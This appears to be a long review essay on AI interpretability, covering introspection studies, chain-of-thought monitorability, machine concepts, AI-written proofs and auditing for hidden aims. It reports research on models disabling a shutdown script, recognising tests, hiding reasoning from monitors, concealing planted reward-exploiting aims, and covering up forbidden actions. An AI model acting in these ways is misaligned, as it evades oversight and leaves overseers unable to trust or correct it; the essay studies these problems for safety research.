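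Other groups have found similar abilities in models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts.

| Model | Noticed an insertion | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B before assistant training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, weaker insertion | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with the direction for refusing requests removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

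The first row shows why false alarms matter, since the untrained model said yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was anything to notice. In another model, whose developers published every stage of its training, the ability appeared only after training on ranked pairs of responses. Some features inside Gemma promote "no" by default, and others suppress those features when something unusual is detected. The large effect of removing the refusal direction suggests that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states, even when they have detected one.

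Prompting can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detected that a concept had been inserted but couldn't reliably identify it, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more content in the reports. With nine possible concepts, a perfect report would carry about 3.17 bits of information, and the Qwen model's answers carried 1.05, about a third of the maximum.

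*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even accurate detection counts as introspection. A model might represent the fact that it is having an unexpected thought, or it might only detect and report irregularities, as a car's warning light can come on even though the car has no representation of its engine. Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't directly demonstrate such a representation in models. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detection can at least be specific. They inserted a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model where it was. Some attention heads distinguished the positions, and others influenced whether the model reported a position at all. Interfering with the second group could stop the model from reporting the position even when that information was available, so a model's denial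 is weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

None of this shows that a model can explain how it adds. A model could identify every inserted concept and still wrongly report that it adds by carrying the 1. An inserted concept is a single strong pattern that stays in place while the model answers, whereas Haiku adds using many features that interact across layers. The Jacobian lens research also suggests that models can report on only a small part of their activations.

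### How much reasoning goes unwritten

The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model needs it to solve long problems. In a standard transformer, each position goes through the layers once, so a result that appears only in the last layer can reach the first only as a token that the model writes and then reads. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text.

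A model's chain of thought can be useful without being a complete account of its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this monitoring is imperfect and might not remain possible. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought generally reveal more about what a model is doing.

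How much this argument covers depends on how long a problem has to be before the model needs to write out its working, and that threshold rose sharply in 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked the properties that make models possible to oversee and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news article on the December report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

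*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes to a similar result from 37 sets of tasks that also cover science, puzzles and programming. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, this was about 3 minutes. For Astra it is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour fits the data. Astra did so well on many of the tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of much longer ones and make the strong assumption that it would fail them all. Without these imaginary sets, the estimate would have been two and a half hours. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

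| Task, answered without working | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

Astra's weak results on Sudoku and KenKen support the argument from length, since both puzzles require trying out possibilities and keeping track of them. But Astra no longer needs to write down any of the steps in a chain of ten lookups, even though those steps also depend on one another.

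These tests measure what models can do when told not to write. In ordinary use they may still write out much of their reasoning, but that text is changing too. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company did not intend. According to The Stack, the UK's AI minister said AISI's tests had found Astra's reasoning text "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning on request, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in normal use.

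The trend seems to follow from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written working to lower perplexity, which developers have always pursued. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It is one divided by the typical probability that the model gives the correct next token, so a typical probability of 25% means a perplexity of 4. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers more evidence of this link and asks all the leading companies to publish how perplexity and reasoning without written working change together.

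OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. draganover mentions press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times. If those reports are correct, the argument from length is weaker for Astra than for a standard transformer, because a result can return to an earlier layer without being written out as a word.

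There is still no evidence that any model can solve a problem without writing out text if the problem would take a person many hours. But the text only has to contain the results the model will need later. If each stage of a ten-hour task would take a person half an hour, the model may write down its conclusion at each stage and leave out how it got there.

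## Whether human concepts are enough

Labels, circuits and written descriptions all translate a network into terms people already use, so even a perfect method would fail if the network relied on something those terms cannot express. The right terms for the Othello network turned out to be ordinary ones, "mine" and "yours". Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a worse possibility, that a model's behavior depends on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make intelligible to a person. If a model relied heavily on such concepts, no tool would let anyone explain it to people.

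### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that models are not like this. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system's knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle allows them as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it, but their account of how networks learn suggests one:

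1. A network can generalise only by compressing its training data, which means finding regularities that are shorter to state than the data.
2. These regularities come from the world, so networks and people tend to find the same ones.
3. People can understand any regularity that has a concise statement, given enough time and the right tools.
4. So people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

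The claim about compression is the best supported. A pendulum's formula and starting position replace any number of measurements and predict later ones. Random labels have no such regularity, so a network trained on them can only memorise them.

But a description can be far shorter than the data and still be too long for a person to understand. The eight billion weights of the smallest Llama 3 model are an example. A short description can also be unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

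A network might also compress its data into many small rules. For example, a model could have 50,000 rules of the form "if the text mentions this, make that word slightly more probable", with several hundred applying to any prompt. A person could understand each rule and still be unable to explain briefly why the rules usually add up to the right prediction. inneratom-ai counted about 286,000 neurons needed for each token in the largest Gemma 3 model, which suggests that language models may be partly like this. Whether such a model would refute the principle depends on whether understanding every part counts as understanding the whole.

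There is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts by itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play, yet probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations.

AI systems can resemble one another more than they resemble people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cite. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and this gap was more likely to appear on propositions with more complex proofs. In *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people.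 It may not, because a machine can also surpass people by calculating further with familiar concepts.

The claim about people's abilities is the least secure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But a person who simulates a network with pencil and paper has only rerun it, so this kind of universality doesn't give understanding. They call for a proof of the stronger kind of universality, and for a definition of the class of complexity. Without that definition, a defender of the strong form could exclude any network that people fail to understand, so no evidence could count against it.

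The weak form needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of variation explained. That measure could mislead because a model's reports depend on its J-space, which holds at most 10% of the variation in its activations.

### Representations without words

The philosopher Paul Humphreys doubted that people could always translate what a network represents, a problem he called representational opacity. Ratti explains that a network's representations are implicit, so someone has to work out what they refer to, often without a known method. They are also distributed, with many units contributing to one feature and each unit contributing to many. In a traditional scientific model, most variables stand for one thing each. Alvarado and Humphreys wrote in 2017 that opaque representations "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and asked whether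 some are "permanently unknowable".

Being distributed is less of a barrier than it may have seemed then, because researchers have since found many features that are spread across neurons. A concept can also be knowable before it has a name. People spent hours scrolling through bad news before anyone coined "doomscrolling", and they would have recognised the habit from a description. Ratti himself replies that opacity blocks only some goals. Biologists may be unable to turn a model into a mechanistic explanation of cancer, but they can still check how it classifies tumours. This reply limits the practical damage but doesn't settle whether anyone could know what the model represents.

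It helps to separate three cases:

| Case | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| People have the concept and a name for it | "Space" in chess, roughly how much of the board a player controls | Finding it in the network |
| People lack the concept but can learn it | A kind of plan that AlphaZero uses and grandmasters miss | Teaching it without a word for it |
| Nobody could hold the concept in mind | A rule with an arbitrary answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no properties | 1,048,576 answers and no shorter description |

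A network could not learn the rule in the last row without seeing nearly every combination, because some of the answers can't be predicted from the others. The compression argument therefore rules out the purest examples. The more realistic danger is a rule with enough pattern for a network to learn but too many parts for a person to keep track of. Such rules are hard to identify, because a person who fails to learn a concept may be able to learn it with better teaching.

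### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn concepts they lack. They started from positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so as to find concepts it had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They then searched for a direction *v* in the activations, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that satisfied this condition at every move:

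*v* · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activations on the worse line)

If *v* stood for active pieces, for example, the pieces would be at least as active throughout the preferred line as in the alternative. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Two filters removed most of the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild the concept's direction more accurately from activation patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A concept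 that passes the novelty test is less typical of human play, but some players may still know it.

Four grandmasters, all world championship title-holders, then attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without being given names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

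| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, their success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

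The results call for caution because the study included few grandmasters, and the lessons may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. The researchers controlled for general learning in the student networks by training some of them on random AlphaZero positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The study is still reasonable evidence that people can learn some machine concepts. It provides little evidence about most machine concepts, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates.

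It is also unclear how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues say that the ideas in the bishop puzzle's concept were known separately, and that combining them in these positions was surprising. They doubt that their written descriptions fully capture the concepts. If understanding requires a description that people can use on new cases, the grandmasters had only part of it, because they could find some of the moves but nobody could state the rule.

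An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a failed attempt to teach a grandmaster a concept that involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples, so even this is not a clear case of a concept a person could never learn.

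### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for concepts that people and machines don't share. If a machine's concept is called "sentiment", people may assume it matches their own, while a new word reminds them that it may not. People can also combine a new word with ordinary language, as in "good, in the model's sense, but short".

Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the word with a preferred response and a rejected one.

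Two of their experiments used new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a Google model. One word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

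The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for "extremely good" responses in this new sense, Gemma wrote ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scored responses. A person could learn something about Gemma's standards this way, though the difference in scores is modest.

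People can use a new word to refer to a concept without knowing what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) therefore asked the model to define its new words, and checked each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. On average across seven concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour and the model's longer definitions produced 83%.

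However, a definition can work on a model without meaning the same thing to a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. To test whether a definition teaches people anything, researchers would also need to ask people to use it to predict the model's responses. And since people chose all seven concepts, the experiment doesn't show that the method can explain a concept people don't already have.

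### Learning from AI-written proofs

Mathematics is another test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for checking proofs. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, and that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

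This proof is a useful test of whether people can follow a machine's results, because the check removes any doubt that the steps are valid. However, understanding the proof would not reveal how Claude found it.

A checked proof establishes that a statement is true, which is different from understanding why. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) illustrates this with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one by one gives 5,050. Writing the list forwards and backwards gives 100 pairs that each add up to 101, so the sum is half of 100 × 101, or 5,050. Both methods prove the result, but only the pairing also gives the sum up to 1,000 without starting again. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a learner who can find where a proof uses an assumption and adapt that step when the assumption changes. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes how to test readers for this kind of knowledge by asking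 which steps depend on which and whether the theorem needs each premise.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a text must be intelligible and give people insight to count as a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the check settles that the hypothesis is true. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, separates generating a proof from checking it, explaining it and absorbing it into the field. AI can speed up the first two without completing the others. Tao also warns that a polished AI proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. Human authors tend to slow down where they found an argument difficult, and the polish can remove this signal.

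Much of the obstacle appears to be length and organisation. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. Alpöge expects that most of the proof is unnecessary. Something similar may be true of AI proofs in general. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared formal proofs with versions that use no intermediate results. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the available compression, while those in a large library written mainly by people achieved 73%. This also weakens the argument from compression, because a system can produce correct mathematics without making it compact.

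*What the Machine Invented* (2026) looked for reusable ideas in the hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October. In one recurring pattern, a proof applied an established method in a setting where nobody seemed to have used it before, much as AlphaZero combined familiar chess ideas in new ways.

People have already learned from shorter AI proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) describes how mathematicians worked through the argument and significantly improved it. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions that Sothanaphan turned an AI system's Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 into an ordinary written argument.

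AI may help with the longer proofs too. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. At ten pages a day, reading 60,000 pages would take more than 16 years, so the Riemann proof in its current form is almost impossible for anyone to hold in mind. If mathematicians with AI help can shorten it to a few hundred pages that others can use, the difficulty was in the presentation. But if it is still almost as long after years of such work, that will be the best evidence so far against the strong form of Explanatory Optimism.

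## How much understanding is enough for each purpose

Few people who want an explanation of a model need to understand the whole model. A person who was refused a loan may need two or three facts, and an engineer may need only the cause of one fault. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden goal needs far more, because the goal could be in whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Who is asking | Question | Explanation that answers it | Test of success |
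|---|---|---|---|
| A person refused a loan | Why was I refused, and what would have changed the decision? | The facts that mattered most, and a change that would reverse the decision | The person can predict the decision on an altered application |
| An engineer | What causes this fault, and what will stop it? | One cause that the engineer can change | The change removes the fault in new cases and causes no others |
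| An auditor | Does the model have an aim its developers don't know about? | The aim, or strong evidence that the search would have found one | The same search finds planted aims and clears models without them |

### A person refused a loan

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, mustrovide the explanation, not the company that built it. It must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

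It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), these postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' credit, to 2 December 2027. But in the original proposal for the amendments, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the delay applies to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the final text kept that structure, the right has applied since August. However, a bank could argue that the right covers nothing until December 2027, because the article that defines high-risk systems is in Chapter III.

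Since 2018, the EU's data protection rules have entitled a person subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer in Austria after an automated credit check. It held that the company has to explain which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. One acceptable way to explain this may be to say how much different data would have changed the result.

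A lender can find out what would get a rejected applicant approved without looking inside the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that applicants need a score of 600 and one scores 560. The lender reruns the model and finds that paying off €3,000 of debt raises the score to 610, while an extra €5,000 of income raises it only to 585. A comparison with a typical successful applicant would instead suggest that income is the main obstacle, because low income accounts for 100 points of the gap and high debts for 50. The rerun results are more useful to the applicant, and anyone can check them by running the altered applications.

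Such an explanation doesn't describe how the model computes the score, which the applicant doesn't need to know. It also can't show whether the lender treats some groups unfairly, because checking for that requires comparing many decisions.

### An engineer fixing a fault

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer. A message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, leaving the series unfinished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script.

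The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found a simpler explanation for what had looked like a drive for self-preservation. The model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes gave the problems priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining any activations.

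This is enough for an engineer, because the new prompt fixes the fault. It is weaker evidence about the model's aims, because a model that gave some weight to its own survival might also obey an unambiguous order.

Sometimes engineers have to repair a test. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 only because the model had become better at recognising tests. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and those for a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A single pair of prompts worked better than features from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

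The 8% is meaningful only if the subtraction stopped the model from recognising the tests and didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. Several other patterns stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail in a scenario where it was possible. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

A fix can also pass its test without removing the cause of the problem. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and usually check the result by asking the model about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them. That might be enough for an engineer who only wants the model to stop giving such answers in ordinary use, but it isn't enough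 for someone who plans to publish the weights, because other people could try to recover the knowledge.

### An auditor looking for a hidden aim

Researchers test auditing methods by planting an aim in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams searched the model with auditing tools, and three of them identified the aim. This shows that people can find a concealed aim in a language model, but four attempts on one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the same teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

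In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent to repeat the search thousands of times. They trained versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, using either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and one correct guess counted as success.

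With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many openings of texts, and had the model under investigation continue them outside the usual chat format. This doesn't involve the model's internals at all. Tools that do, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), helped on average only with the easiest group of models:

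| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of tools that look inside |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

A tool can make an audit worse by distracting the agent. It can also find the right evidence without the agent understanding it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Autoencoder features did help with another group of models, which were critical of laws regulating AI. There, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The agent was Haiku, one of Anthropic's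 smaller models, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same clues.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, because narrow extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Some evidence comes from a model with no planted aim. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited it with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. They found cases where the model's activations indicated a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and confirmed them with other methods.

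### Why finding is easier than ruling out

A researcher can show that a model has a certain mechanism by finding it once and testing it with an intervention, however much of the model remains unexplained. Showing that no such mechanism exists requires accounting for every part of the model that could contain one, including parts that are inactive in every test. If a hidden aim became active only after a particular five-token phrase, a researcher would have about 3 × 10²⁵ possible phrases to test with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

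How reassuring an unsuccessful search is depends on how likely it was to succeed. If *p* is the probability of a hidden aim before the audit and *s* is the chance that the audit would detect one, then after an audit that finds nothing

remaining probability = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

provided the audit never raises a false alarm. Suppose *p* is 10%. With the best AuditBench tool (*s* = 58%), the remaining probability is about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, which leaves it at about 8%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the audit would have to detect more than 99% of hidden aims.

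Repeating the audit helps less than it would if runs were independent, in which case ten runs with a 22.2% chance each would find the aim 92% of the time. The same agent tends to miss the same things. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

AuditBench also can't measure how well an auditor recognises a model without a planted behaviour, since all 56 of its models have one. When the researchers changed activations to make models more honest, the models often confessed to misbehaviour they had not been trained in, and the agent wasted time investigating these false alarms.

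Companies face the same difficulty when they test behaviour before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that look for actions such as resisting shutdown or rigging an evaluation. The audits run each model 20 times in each of 16 scenarios. If all 320 runs were valid and none showed misbehaviour, the true rate in those scenarios would probably be below 1%, but the rate in other scenarios would still be unknown. Several models also scored well on one test, never trying to copy themselves out of the system, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

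Looking inside a model could in principle work better than testing its behaviour, because a mechanism exists in the weights even when no test activates it. But most current tools describe activations on a sample of prompts, and leave part of each activation unexplained. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that such errors prevent very confident conclusions even if models can't disguise their internal states, and that they are not clearly easier to fix than the problems with testing behaviour. It still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

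The search is easier if the auditor has a trusted earlier version of the model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training, and used the differences to find the planted behaviour. This comparison narrows the search to what the extra training changed, so it can't show that the earlier version is free of problems.

### Explanations on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that works on every input researchers have tried may fail on others. For example, one version of the two-neuron network has an extra neuron that subtracts any amount by which the distance between its two inputs exceeds 10. The explanation "it computes the distance" is always right when both inputs are between 0 and 10, so more tests in that range would not reveal that it fails elsewhere. For inputs of 15 and 0, the explanation predicts 15, but the network outputs 10.

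testingthewaters raises this objection to the recent evidence that most neurons are easy to interpret. Explanations are most valuable in situations nobody has seen, so it matters a great deal which texts the researchers used to test them. The post asks for tests on nonsense, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, strange tokens that make models behave erratically, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

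Such failures have already occurred. DeepMind's team expected its autoencoder-based classifiers to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, but they fell furthest behind on those inputs. In AuditBench, tools that helped the agent with one kind of training often made it worse on another. This matters less to the loan applicant, because the lender can run the altered application through the model. But an auditor worries most about situations that no test resembles, such as the first time a model has a real opportunity to escape human control.

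### The dispute over aims

Mechanistic interpretability began with a goal that, if met, would have satisfied the auditor. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would help people anticipate safety problems in future models. Nanda describes one version of the plan as reverse-engineering a model completely "so we can say for sure there's no deception there".

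In December 2025, DeepMind's team said it had moved away from this goal over the previous year. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Dictionaries of features still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Models often compensate when researchers disable part of them, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work as agents, writing long chains of thought and using tools, so a single action could depend on many separate runs of the network.

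The team also saw new opportunities because recent models sometimes deceive users or recognise tests, which lets researchers study these problems directly. The team now chooses a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models. It tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the model's internals. The team warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but miss real deception.

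Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026, emphasising urgency more than disappointment. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, people want to know what the model was "thinking" and what led to its decision. These are engineering questions about a particular event, and a partial explanation can answer them.

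The main argument for keeping the original goal is that nothing else would give an auditor a guarantee. A forum comment, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, gives the example of being sure that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could offer that matters as much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken". The critics have a point about proxy tasks, because most of these tasks, including the search for planted aims, reward finding something. A field that follows them could improve for years without getting better at ruling anything out.

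A guarantee would be valuable, but that doesn't show that researchers can obtain one. DeepMind's team doesn't claim that they can't, but it regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more elsewhere. One of its reasons, that superposition is an obstacle, has become less secure because Cammarata now disputes the evidence for superposition. He offers his alternative as a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in it. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to assemble labelled neurons into an account of the whole model.

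Other critics think the field was wrong to start from small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a mind, and that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp will capture its mechanisms. They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons that correspond to whole concepts, and studying how these affect behaviour. The subtraction that repaired the Sonnet tests was an example of this approach. It supports their view of what is useful now, though it doesn't show that a detailed account is impossible.

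*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to the broader charge that the research has produced little of value. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to design an image classifier that was then among the best, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for language models. These examples are good evidence that looking inside networks is useful, but in each case engineers used a partial explanation to improve a model, which gives an auditor no reason to expect a complete one.
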